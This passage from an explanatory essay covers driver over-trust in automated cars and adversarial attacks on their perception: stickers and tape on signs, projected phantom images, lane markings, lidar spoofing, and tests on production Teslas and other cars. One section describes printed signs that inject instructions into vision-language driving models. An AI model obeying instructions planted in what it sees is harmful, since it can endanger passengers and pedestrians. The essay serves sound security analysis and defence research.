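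Also, none of the 76 drivers drove manually through the same scene. Three seconds is short enough that some people would probably have hit the obstacle even without automation. But manual drivers could hardly have said they crashed because they expected the car to steer.

The warning about objects in the lane did not prevent these crashes. The drivers had heard it half an hour earlier and had since watched the car handle everything it met. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers learn from experience what to expect of the car, and that this expectation leads them to let an obstacle get closer before they act. If so, a driver can know about the limitation and still wait for the car to brake.

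### Pedestrians and the car's display

A driverless car has nobody to wave a pedestrian across, so designers have proposed displays on the front that signal whether the car will stop. Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019), in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, tested what happens when such a display is wrong. In virtual reality, 18 people each decided 12 times whether to step into the road in front of an approaching car. A green figure meant that the car would stop, and a yellow hand meant that it would not. For nine of the participants, the display did not match what the car did in the ninth trial.

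In the 207 trials with a correct display, everyone did what it indicated. In the nine trials with a false one, everyone waited. Some stayed on the pavement because they saw a yellow hand, although the car had stopped, while others saw a green figure but did not step out because the car kept coming. Ratings of trust and safety dropped after the error and recovered in the next trial. At the end, seven of the nine people said that the car had behaved as they expected.

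Holländer and colleagues see this fast recovery as a basis for over-trust. However, nobody did anything dangerous, and it is not obviously a mistake to trust a display again when it has been right 11 times out of 12. The statistics are also weak, because the tests treat each group's 108 ratings as independent, though they came from only nine people. Over all 12 trials, the group with the faulty display felt safer than the other group.

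Only four or five participants can have encountered the dangerous error, in which the display signals the pedestrian to cross but the car keeps driving. Even if a third of all pedestrians would step out in that situation, there would be roughly a one-in-seven chance that a group this small included none of them.

A later simulator experiment, reported in *External human-machine interfaces can be misleading* (2020), did record such behaviour. When the display failed for the first time, 35 percent of participants in two of the groups walked onto the road. Their trust then fell and their sense of risk rose sharply. Displays that gave information in advance also prompted people to cross earlier. The researchers concluded that people may rely too much on the display and too little on the car's own movement. This is much better evidence of over-trust than a quick recovery in ratings, because the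 participants acted on the display when it was wrong.

### Assistants that hold a conversation

Iris and the Danish commentary worked from scripts. Carmakers have since begun to offer assistants with a face or a character, and language models let an assistant answer whatever the driver asks. In *ChatGPT on the Road*, Bond, Choe and colleagues (2025) had 40 people drive a moving simulator with no assistant, with a scripted one and with one based on ChatGPT. The drivers rated the ChatGPT assistant as more competent and more lifelike than the scripted one, and reported more affective trust (trust based on feeling) in it. Their acceleration and lane position also varied less with the ChatGPT assistant than with the scripted one or with none.

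These participants were driving manually, at Level 0, so although the experiment shows that fluent conversation makes an assistant seem competent, it doesn't show that it makes people trust a car's driving, let alone stop watching it. If anything, participants drove more steadily with the assistant.

*The Agent Is Not Your Driver*, a position paper by Hardin (2026), argues that drivers who find a car's assistant intelligent may credit the driving software with the same intelligence. Hardin points out that the two are usually separate programs. When asked why the car braked, the assistant may have to infer an answer from the car's behaviour, much as a passenger would, yet it speaks as though it were the car. Hardin cites a 2025 review by Ban and Jeon as showing that humanlike agents increase drivers' over-reliance on driving features, but he has no experiment of his own on the question.

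Hardin reports that one experiment used separate voices for the driving system and for entertainment, and found no significant difference in trust. Those agents had voices but no faces or bodies, so the result may not apply to more humanlike ones. It does suggest that few drivers distinguish the programming from the voice on their own, even when the design hints at the difference.

Hardin proposes a more direct test, in which researchers would tell some participants during the drive how closely the assistant is connected to the driving system, tell the others nothing, and compare how their trust changes. If people trusted the driving less once they learned that the assistant had no part in it, the assistant's fluency must have been raising their trust.

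### Minutes of trust

A name, a voice or a commentary can change people's trust in a self-driving car, or their reliance on it, within minutes. Random assignment makes that conclusion fairly secure, even where the measures are poor, but it cannot show how long the change lasts. A driver might stop noticing Iris's voice after a week, or grow attached to it over a year.

A short experiment also cannot reproduce months without a failure. A reliable car will almost never fail during a study, so the researcher has to stage the failure. Victor and colleagues staged one after 30 minutes, and at least a quarter of the drivers were already waiting for the car to act. An owner has had far longer to form that expectation, but may also have seen the car make mistakes that did not occur during the half hour on the test track.

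Experiments on public roads last somewhat longer. In *Do you trust me?*, most drivers did not intervene when the car made a sudden evasive manoeuvre after a couple of hours of driving. The researchers did not ask the drivers about trust but inferred it from their inaction. However, the drivers may have been right not to intervene, since the car was already avoiding the hazard, or they may not have had time to decide.

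Participants also know that the researchers do not intend to let them get hurt. Having an experimenter in the back seat may make some drivers relax, because somebody else is responsible for safety, and others watch the road more carefully, because they are being observed. The 28 percent could therefore be too high or too low for ordinary drivers. Pipkorn and colleagues doubt that researchers could make a test much more realistic without a real risk of crashing, which they could not ethically impose.

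## How a small change to an input fools a vision system

The drivers on the Swedish test track expected the car to handle the obstacle because it had handled everything else for half an hour. Similarly, an owner whose car has read signs correctly for a year, even in rain, at dusk and when the signs were dirty, has some reason to think a few stickers on one won't matter.

Dirt lands on a sign at random, but an attacker chooses changes to fool the car's software. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared random and chosen changes to images of handwritten digits. When random noise made the digits hardly readable, a model still classified 51 percent of them correctly. With changes about one-sixteenth as strong that the researchers computed for that model, it classified none correctly. They called the images with these computed changes "adversarial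 examples".

### A limit on every pixel

A model receives an image as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. Suppose that each number runs from 0 to 1. During training, software adjusts the model to reduce its *loss*, a number that is high when the output is far from the correct label. An attacker leaves the model alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss. If *x* is the original image, *y* its correct label, *f* the model, *L* the loss and *δ* the list of changes, the attacker looks for the *δ* that

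maximises *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), with |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every input *i*.

The altered image *x* + *δ* is an adversarial example if the model labels *x* correctly and *x* + *δ* wrongly. The limit *ε* (epsilon) is meant to keep the change small enough that a person notices little or nothing. At *ε* = 0.01, no pixel value changes by more than 1 percent of its range, or about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

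Yan and Yin distinguish targeted attacks, which try to produce a particular wrong label, from untargeted attacks, which try to produce any wrong label. The stickers that made a vision system read a stop sign as "speed limit 45" were a targeted attack. They also distinguish white-box attackers, who know the model's internal settings, from black-box attackers, who can only observe its outputs.

Keeping their software secret protects carmakers less than it might, because an example made to fool one model sometimes fools another. In Szegedy and colleagues' digit experiments, examples computed for a small network fooled a larger one of the same design in 6.6 percent of cases, and examples computed for the larger network fooled the smaller one in 20.3 percent. Random noise stronger than those changes fooled neither network.

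The limit on each pixel only roughly measures what people notice. Shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel can change thousands of pixel values by far more than 0.01, and nobody would see the difference. A sticker on a sign also exceeds the limit wherever it covers the sign, though the sign remains easy to read. Researchers who alter real objects therefore tend to stop requiring a small *ε*, but still require that a person sees the object correctly.

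### Why experience with noise misleads

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains the effect with a simple model that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose the model has 100,000 inputs, about as many as a colour image of 180 by 180 pixels. Each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each input by 0.01.

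If every change has the same sign as its weight, all the changes push the score in the same direction:

100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10.

If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel out. What typically remains grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.03.

The aligned changes therefore move the score about 300 times as far as random changes of the same size. If the score started 5 above the threshold, the attacker could bring it down to the threshold with half of the permitted change. Random noise would typically have to change every input by about 1.6 to do the same, which is impossible when inputs range from 0 to 1.

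Rain, dirt and sensor noise behave much more like random changes than aligned ones, because nothing selects them to match the model's weights. They are not perfectly random, since mud covers a patch and shade darkens a whole side of the sign. If a car reads dirty signs correctly for a year, that is good evidence that it can read dirty signs, but very little evidence about how it handles a change that somebody has computed. A sharper camera doesn't help in this example, because with ten times as many inputs, the aligned shift grows tenfold and the random one only about threefold.

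Real vision networks pass their inputs through many nonlinear layers, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are still close to linear around any given image, because engineers design them that way to make training easier. To test this, they measured how the loss changed with each input, then shifted every input by the same small amount in the direction that raised the loss. Shifting each input by 0.007, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image, changed a large network's label for a photograph.

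*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this explanation as "currently generally accepted". Later work undermined it. A common type of deep network consists of many linear pieces joined at their edges. If the explanation were right, an ordinary image and its adversarial version should lie on roughly the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the path between the two images and found that it crossed many pieces, typically more than a path in a random direction did. Ji, Hu and colleagues write in *The Outline of Deception* (2025) that there is still no widely accepted explanation of why adversarial changes work.

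The arithmetic is still correct for linear models, and it shows how changes too small to notice can add up. For deep networks, the direct measurement by Szegedy and colleagues is better evidence that chosen changes fool a network more effectively than random ones, because it doesn't depend on any theory of why they do.

### Whether people are affected too

There is a little evidence that adversarial changes could mislead people as well as models, in which case a driver would share some of the car's confusion. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the changes generated for several networks, and a frog shape emerged that people can recognise. The paper suggests that some changes add features of another kind of object, which could mislead people too, but it does not rule out other reasons why the changes affect networks.

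However, averaging strengthens whatever the patterns have in common, so the frog may be far too faint to notice in any single altered image. Recognising a frog in the pattern is also different from mistaking the altered picture for a frog. The overlap is therefore unlikely to give a driver useful warning.

### From an image file to a roadside sign

An attacker who edits an image file controls every pixel. On a real sign, a printer has to reproduce the change, and then light, weather and the camera lens alter it before it reaches the model. Eykholt and colleagues list the difficulties a physical attack faces. The camera's distance and angle to the sign keep changing as the car approaches, the light changes, and the sign or lens may be dirty. The attacker cannot alter the background, and the camera must be able to register the change.

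From far enough away, a camera can't capture the faintest and finest patterns on a sign. The stop sign in one experiment was 76 centimetres wide. If it covers 40 pixels in the camera image, each pixel averages about 2 centimetres of the sign, and finer detail is lost. At twice the distance, each pixel averages about 4 centimetres. This is one reason physical attacks use broad patches that people can easily see.

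The attacker also needs a single pattern *δ* that raises the average loss over a range of distances, angles and lighting, which is a stricter condition than the one in the definition. Eykholt and colleagues approximated that range with photographs of real signs and with artificial changes such as cropping and altered brightness.

The 100 percent success rate in the stationary test came from 15 combinations of distance and angle, so the true rate could plausibly be about 85 percent. It was also the result for the best sticker design. A second design, which imitated written graffiti, produced the intended label in 10 of the 15 positions, and a faint change to the arrow on a right-turn sign did so in 11.

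The stationary photographs were taken from 5 to 40 feet, which is late to decide to stop. A car at 30 mph that first recognized the sign at 40 feet would have to brake at about 7.4 metres per second squared, close to the limit on a dry road. A car that had read the sign correctly from further away would already be slowing down. The drive-by test is therefore more informative, although the car never exceeded 20 mph. That test began about 250 feet from the sign, and the 84.8 percent figure comes from classifying every tenth video frame.

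### The argument about moving cars

In the same year, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that movement would protect cars from the attacks then known. They altered 100 images of stop signs to fool YOLO, a widely used object detector, then printed the images on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. The table gives the share of prints in which YOLO found a stop sign, for the attack that worked best at close range.

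| | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered prints | 65% | 28% |
| Altered prints | 29% | 27% |
| Altered as a share of unaltered | 45% | 96% |

The attack removed more than half of the detections from half a metre away, but had almost no effect from a metre and a half. Lu and colleagues concluded that an approaching car would classify most frames correctly and so usually make the right decision. They left open whether anyone could construct changes that worked in most viewing conditions. They wrote that adversarial examples might well prove "a curiosity with little practical impact" if nobody could.

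The data only weakly support their conclusion about approaching cars. At the longer distance, YOLO missed 72 percent of the unaltered signs, so an attack had few detections left to remove. Another of their attacks, designed for a sign classifier, became more effective with distance. Most importantly, they computed each change for a single view and then tested it in other views, which shows only that changes made this way are fragile.

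Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, responded by computing changes that would work across a whole range of views. They 3D-printed a plastic turtle with a surface pattern meant to make a standard image classifier output "rifle". In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier output "rifle" 82 times, some other wrong label 16 times and a kind of turtle twice. They also made a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso, which worked in 59 of 100 photographs. The wider the range of views, the larger the change generally had to be.

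This answered the objection about viewpoint, but the turtle and the stickered stop sign had both fooled classifiers, which label a picture that somebody has already cropped. A car needs a detector, which must first find the sign in the scene. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), the sceptics ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt and colleagues' pictures and videos. Both found the stickered signs about as well as clean ones.

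Lu and colleagues gave several reasons for the difference. Cropping closely around the sign removes most of the effect of distance and angle before classification begins. The classifier worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so altering a few pixels had a large effect. A detector never places its box exactly, so the pattern keeps shifting within the box. The detector can also use the scene around the sign. They claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune.

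Two months later, the sceptics Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. Their attacks also worked with physical objects, but they needed large changes. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) extended the sticker method after finding that the original kind of sticker was not enough. Its posters and stickers made a detector miss a real stop sign, and other stickers made it report stop signs where there were none.

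The sceptics were therefore right that stickers made for a classifier need not fool a detector, but movement alone did not solve the problem. Larger changes were easier to see, however. *ShapeShifter* (2018), which describes another attack on Faster R-CNN, acknowledges that a person would probably notice the altered signs, though probably not misread them. The paper also shows ordinary stop signs, some with graffiti or in another language, that the detector got wrong without an attack. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens.

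Acting on the majority of frames can protect a car from a weak attack, but it can also make a strong attack more likely to succeed. Suppose a car takes a majority vote over five frames that err independently. An attack that succeeds in 30 percent of frames would fool the car in only 16 percent of votes, while one that succeeds in 84.8 percent of frames would fool it in 97 percent. Successive frames look alike and tend to err together, which weakens both effects. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) similarly found that tracking objects across frames made attacks harder but did not stop carefully designed ones.

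More recent attacks are less conspicuous. Ji and colleagues fit their patches to the rim of a sign, leaving its word or number clear, and report success rates of up to 90 percent. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to produce patterns that resemble logos or street art but are labeled by a model as a traffic sign. In physical tests, these patterns succeeded 83.3 percent of the time, averaged over different distances, angles, lighting and sign types. An attacker could put such a pattern on a billboard or the back of a van without touching a real sign.

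Another objection is that nobody would bother to put stickers on a sign to fool a car. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that covering a stop sign with a bag or knocking it down takes less effort and expertise. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a safe car has to cope with missing ones anyway. This is a strong argument against treating stickers as the main danger on the road. But when a sign is missing, the driver may slow down because the junction looks odd, whereas a stickered sign gives her no such hint.

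### Lanes and laser scanners

Attackers can also target lane detection and laser scanners. Lane-detection software outputs the position of the lane lines, so an attack tries to shift that position sideways. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) mentions road patterns resembling dirt that mislead lane detection, and *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes markings that led a Tesla on Autopilot towards oncoming traffic. A small steering error is enough to take a car out of its lane. At 30 metres per second, a car that steers 2 degrees off course moves sideways by about a metre every second, and a typical car has slightly less than that to spare on each side. A laser scanner works out distance from the time a pulse takes to return, so a return after 200 nanoseconds means an object 30 metres away. In a spoofing attack, the attacker sends light that reaches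 the sensor at that moment, and the scanner records a false point 30 metres away. Enough false points can look like an obstacle. Spoofing needs equipment aimed at the sensor, while a pattern on the road works on any vulnerable car that passes.

### Signs that give instructions

Some developers now build driving systems around vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. DriveLM, a research system, answers a chain of questions such as "Is there a pedestrian?" before producing a driving command. Developers hope that a model trained on a large share of human writing and pictures will handle scenes that are rare in driving data. But because such a model can use the words in a scene, someone can influence it by putting words there.

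Burbano and colleagues tested this with printed signs. The attacker could not see inside the model, but could query it in advance and knew its general instructions. The best success rates they report are 81.8 percent on DriveLM in simulation and at least 87 percent on a small robotic vehicle, so typical rates may be lower.

With pedestrians crossing the street, DriveLM still chose to stop when a person held a sign that read "Go Onward" or "Proceed". When the researchers changed only the colours of the "Proceed" sign, DriveLM chose to go. A human driver would consider who was holding the sign and whether the pedestrians were out of the way, and the colour would hardly matter.

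The stickers made a model mistake one sign for another. Here the model may read every word correctly but wrongly treat the words as instructions it must follow. Software can't solve this by ignoring all written instructions, because a car must obey a sign that closes a road. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with the words "TURN RIGHT". Depending on the sign, those words direct the car around a roadblock, point to a car park, or send the car off a cliff.

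Chang and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with both helpful and misleading signs. The models could generally read the text but often made little use of it when planning. Models with better spatial reasoning were more affected by the signs, and they followed misleading instructions more readily than helpful warnings. This would be dangerous in a car, which could follow an advertisement's instruction to turn and ignore a notice that the road ahead was closed. However, the main tests concerned image editing and household tasks, such as whether to use a microwave with an "out of use" notice on it, so they are weak evidence of how often a driving system would make such errors. Newer models may also perform differently.

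Language models may also make driving systems more robust in other ways. In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested driving models on 250 scenes under 11 kinds of interference. Systems with a language model withstood most simulated sensor problems, such as fog, snow and motion blur, better than systems without one. But the systems with a language model did badly when the interference affected their text instructions, for example through missing words, passengers' conversation or a malicious command. A driver would not learn about this weakness from seeing such a car handle snow well.

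None of these experiments shows that a car on sale would obey a stranger's sign. DriveLM is a research system. Liao and colleagues had to rebuild two of the systems they tested from published descriptions, because most driving systems of this type are commercial and closed. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell which production cars, if any, depend on a language model to steer or brake, or what other software checks its commands.

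### How far defences have come

Training on images with random noise fails as a defence, for the reason the linear example suggests. Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier got 89.4 percent of adversarial images wrong, and it still got 86 to 90 percent wrong after training with random noise of the same maximum size as the adversarial changes. *Adversarial training*, in which software keeps computing new adversarial examples and teaches the model their correct labels, reduced the error on the same kind of attack to 17.9 percent. When the model did err, it was still very confident, giving the wrong label an average score of 81.4 percent.

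Formally, adversarial training chooses the model's settings *θ* to

minimise the average over the training images of max *L*(*f_θ*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), where the maximum is over all *δ* with |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε*.

The developer must therefore choose *ε* and the type of change in advance, and the model may still be weak against larger changes or changes of another type. In 2018, *ShapeShifter* called adversarial training the most promising defence, but said it had not yet scaled to large collections of photographs and might not work against large, visible changes.

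Another method, *randomised smoothing*, offers a guarantee. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and outputs the label that the model gives most often. If *σ* is the strength of the noise, *p_A* the share of copies that receive the top label and *p_B* the share that receive the runner-up, then no change shorter than

*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p_A*) − Φ⁻¹(*p_B*))

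can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared parts. In practice the software estimates the shares from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

With *σ* = 0.5 and shares of 90 and 10 percent, *R* is about 0.64. The imperceptible change in the linear example, 0.01 on each of 100,000 inputs, has a length of about 3.2, and a sticker that changes 2,000 inputs by 0.5 has a length of about 22. The guarantee is sound, but it covers neither change in this example. More noise would extend it but also make the sign harder to classify.

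In their 2025 review, Yan and Yin still describe adversarial training and randomised smoothing as the two promising directions for defence. That year, Ma and colleagues reported their 83.3 percent success rate for attacks using physical patterns. Research has made some attacks harder, but it has not produced a general defence that a carmaker could simply add.

A defence can also do harm. Suppose an attacker alters one sign in a million, and a defence stops every attack but makes the car misread an extra one in every thousand ordinary signs. The defence would cause about 1,000 new errors for each one it prevented. *Motivating the Rules of the Game* makes this point without the numbers, and argues that designers must build cars that stay safe when sign detection fails for any reason. For instance, a map that records the stop sign works equally well against stickers, graffiti and a storm.

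Maps are less help against a written instruction, because roadworks and closures are often too recent to appear on them. Chang and colleagues tried six existing defences for language-based systems and found that they also blocked many helpful signs. Their own defence uses separate software to describe the scene and to decide what to do, and judges how reliable each sign is between those two steps. They report that it kept more than 95 percent of the helpful signs and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3 percent. Other researchers have yet to attack the defence with full knowledge of how it works.

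## Attack tests on cars as sold

Carmakers keep their driving software closed, so researchers who want to fool it usually design an alteration using their own model, print it, and drive a real car past it. They can rarely tell why an attack worked or failed. But these tests include the car's camera, tracking and any checks the maker has added, all of which were missing when Eykholt and colleagues classified cropped photographs of a stop sign with stickers on it.

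### Speed limits read wrongly

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, altered speed limit signs in shades of grey so the changes could pass for wear or sun damage. They computed about 1,500 designs, displayed them on a television screen in front of a camera, and kept about 100 that fooled a second research model from nearly every viewing position. They chose by hand which of these to print. They then drove a production car past the printed signs on an Israeli test track at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded the output of its sign-recognition system.

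About 40 percent of the printed signs fooled the system, and those signs fooled it on almost every lap. The 40 percent includes signs that made the system freeze for about a minute. An attacker's first attempt would probably do worse, because the printed signs were the best of 1,500 designs. The paper doesn't name the car or its maker, and it includes no reply from the maker. It also doesn't report any change in how the car drove.

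In 2020 the security company McAfee showed that a misread sign could change a car's speed. It tested a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, both with Mobileye EyeQ3 cameras. Four computer-generated stickers on a 35 mph sign made the camera read it as 85. The researchers then tried fewer stickers, and eventually a two-inch strip of black tape that lengthened the middle stroke of the 3 was enough.

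The tape did not have to match a computed pattern, so it is closer to ordinary damage than to laboratory adversarial examples. An accidental scuff in the same place might have had the same effect.

On these cars, double-tapping the cruise-control lever set the speed to the limit the camera had read. In McAfee's demonstration, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. MIT Technology Review's news report *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* says both cars sped up by the full 50 mph, which doesn't match McAfee's account. The car also displayed the 85 mph limit, which gave an attentive driver an earlier chance to notice the error.

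McAfee reported its findings to Tesla and Mobileye in the autumn of 2019. Both were grateful, but neither said it planned to fix the cameras already on the road. Mobileye said that newer versions dealt with the problem. In what McAfee called very limited testing, a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera did not misread the sign. Tesla did not answer emails from Fortune (2020).

### Lanes and objects that were not there

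Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reports tests of lane detection on a Tesla with software version 2018.6.1. The team first tried to hide a real lane line. Faint changes failed, and the team thought a driver would notice the patches that worked. The team suspected that Tesla had trained its network on many broken and partly covered lines.

To create a fake lane, the team then stuck a few small markings on the ground at an intersection. Autopilot treated them as a continuation of the line on the car's right. Halfway across, it mistook the left-hand line of the road ahead for the right-hand one and led the car into the oncoming lane. The training that helps a network follow worn lines may also cause it to detect a line where there are only a few stickers. Morgulis and colleagues said that the lab had not yet demonstrated the fake lane in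 real driving conditions.

Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern", since a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to do so. This fairly describes the driver's duty at Level 2, but the crashes on the Swedish test track showed that drivers don't always carry it out in time.

The lab also made the car's automatic wipers start in dry weather by showing a pattern on a screen. Tesla objected that the screen was directly in front of the windscreen, where no driver would encounter one. This objection is better because it concerns the test itself and doesn't depend on what drivers do.

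In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested cars using only projected images and images on screens. They called an image a phantom if a car treated it as a solid object. When they projected a pedestrian onto a closed road, a Tesla Model X on cruise control braked from 18 to 14 mph. They also used a television screen in place of a roadside billboard. When they hid a stop sign for half a second in an advertisement on the screen, Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. In another test, described in Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*, projected lane lines made the Tesla steer towards oncoming traffic.

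*Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (Schneier, 2020) reports that an image lasting 0.42 seconds was enough to fool the Tesla reliably, and one lasting an eighth of a second was enough to fool the Mobileye 630, a device that alerts drivers. The Tesla figure came from a projection onto a white screen two metres in front of the car, so an image at the roadside might have to last longer. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector* (2021) reports that the Mobileye device also gave a false alert for a sign projected from a drone.

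The Tesla's radar and ultrasonic sensors had nothing solid to detect where the pedestrian seemed to stand. Nassi and colleagues believe the software follows a "better safe than sorry" policy and brakes on the camera's evidence alone. There is good reason for this, since a car that braked only when two kinds of sensor agreed would ignore phantoms but also any real pedestrian the radar missed.

The researchers told Threatpost that Mobileye saw "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw", because its system had recognised the image of a street sign it was shown. Tesla declined to comment because the researchers had changed the car's configuration to switch on an experimental stop-sign feature. The researchers replied that the tests with the projected pedestrian and projected lanes did not depend on that change.

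Mobileye's reply is reasonable if the device's job is to find pictures of signs. But a driver wants to know only about signs that apply to her, and she would dismiss one that flashed up in a hamburger advertisement.

A painted wall is the reverse of a phantom because it is a solid obstacle that looks like open road. In 2025 Mark Rober, who makes popular science videos, tested a Tesla against one. The car hit the wall, according to the title of a forum thread about the video, *Tesla drives into Wile E. Coyote fake road wall*. Rober's test compared cameras with lidar, and the set-up favours lidar because a wall reflects laser pulses whatever is painted on it. Drivers don't meet such walls on public roads, and a single staged collision cannot show how often a car would miss a more ordinary obstacle. Tesla also sells Autopilot and Full Self-Driving as different packages, so a result for one doesn't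 show how the other would behave. The closest equivalent in traffic may be the Florida crash of 2016, in which the cameras probably failed to distinguish a white trailer from the sky.

### Four cars and thirty attacks

These tests each covered only one or two makes of system, and an attack that works is more likely to be made public than one that fails. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, give a better idea of how often attacks fail. They tested four recent cars against three published methods for hiding signs. They agreed with the makers not to reveal which cars, but all four are on a list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson.

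One car recognised stop signs, two recognised 25 mph signs, and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack. The researchers used two research models to compute stickers for each attack method. That gave six altered signs for each function, or 30 combinations in total. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as a success if the car did not display the sign when it should have.

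Two of the 30 combinations succeeded, or 6.67 percent. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6 percent against research models other than the ones used to compute the attacks. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the car that recognised both kinds of sign, which missed two of the six altered stop signs in every run and detected the other four every time.

Four functions withstood every design and the fifth failed completely against two, so the average of one missed sign in fifteen does not describe a typical car. An attacker who knew which car to expect could succeed far more often than that.

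The published success rates also poorly predicted which attacks would work. The method with the highest rate, 89.8 percent, failed against all four cars, although its inventors had reported fooling a commercial vehicle. The sticker method that Eykholt and colleagues had adapted for detectors had the lowest rate, 18.9 percent, but was one of the two that worked.

Three runs are too few to estimate an attack's success rate precisely. An attack that works half the time would succeed in all three runs one time in eight, and one that works 30 percent of the time would fail in all three about one time in three. The overall result, that 84 of the 90 runs failed, is more reliable than any single entry.

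Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts all sales of five brands, though the researchers tested only four of them, and assumes that every model of a brand has the same system as the model they drove.

The 6.67 percent is not comparable to the 40 percent that Morgulis and colleagues reported, because the two studies defined success differently. Morgulis and colleagues tried to make the car report a wrong number and counted an attack as a failure if the car reported nothing, which is the result Wang and colleagues counted as a success.

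### A sign seen once

To find out why the attacks did so badly, Wang and colleagues tested whether cars store the signs they detect. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, took the sign away for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved every time as if the sign were still there. Ordinary tracking keeps an object for about three seconds at most, so these cars evidently store a sign's type and position until they pass it.

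With such a memory, one good view of a sign is enough. An attacker who wants to hide a real sign must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. An attacker who wants to fake a sign has to succeed only once. If there are *n* such moments, and the attack succeeds at each with probability *p* independently of the others, then

chance of hiding the sign = *pⁿ*

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

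For ten moments this gives:

| Success at each moment | Hiding a sign | Faking a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 35% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 10% | nearly 0% | 65% |

An attack that hides a sign from the car at 90 percent of moments would keep it hidden for the whole approach only about a third of the time. A crude fake sign that the car detects at one moment in ten would enter its memory on about two approaches in three.

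The moments are not independent. A sign looks much the same from 20 metres as from 19, so stickers that work at one distance tend to work at the next. If all ten moments succeeded or failed together, hiding and faking would both work 90 percent of the time. The true chance of hiding the sign in this example is probably between 35 and 90 percent. In the car tests, the three runs had the same outcome in all 30 combinations, which suggests strong dependence.

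Success also varies with distance, and a low rate over one part of the approach can make a hiding attack fail. Wang and colleagues tested the sticker method on the kind of research model it was designed to fool. It hid the stop sign in at least 99.9 percent of frames beyond 20 metres, but in only 10 percent between 5 and 10 metres. The average over all distances was 56.8 percent. Using a version of the formula with these rates, they calculated a 6.6 percent chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach.

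This calculation makes the car look safer than it is, because it counts an attack as a failure if the car detects the stop sign at any point before passing it. At 30 mph, a car that first detected the sign from 10 metres could hardly stop in time, so an attacker needs to hide the sign only until it is too late to stop. If the car has one chance to detect the sign in each five-metre stretch, then at the measured rates the stickers would hide it for the whole approach about 0.7 percent of the time, but until the car was 15 metres away about 65 percent of the time.

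The slow speed of the tests also favoured the cars. They started about 50 metres from the sign, a distance that takes 22 seconds to cover at 5 mph but less than four at 30 mph. If a car had one chance per second to detect the sign, and the attack had a 90 percent probability of defeating each one, the sign would go undetected on about 10 percent of approaches at 5 mph and 66 percent at 30 mph.

Memory also cannot explain all the failed attacks. The one car without it resisted every attack, and the only car that was fooled had it. Many of the stickers may not have worked on the cars' software at any distance. Wang and colleagues call memory only one potential major factor.

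Wang and colleagues did not try to fake signs on the four cars. On six research models, they calculated that one team's attack for hiding signs would succeed on 12.4 percent of approaches, and the same team's attack for faking them on 64.2 percent. The advertisement also suggests that faking a sign is easier than hiding one, since showing a stop sign for half a second was enough to stop a Tesla. The effect of memory on a misread sign, such as McAfee's altered 35, depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one, which they leave open.

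### From the test track to traffic

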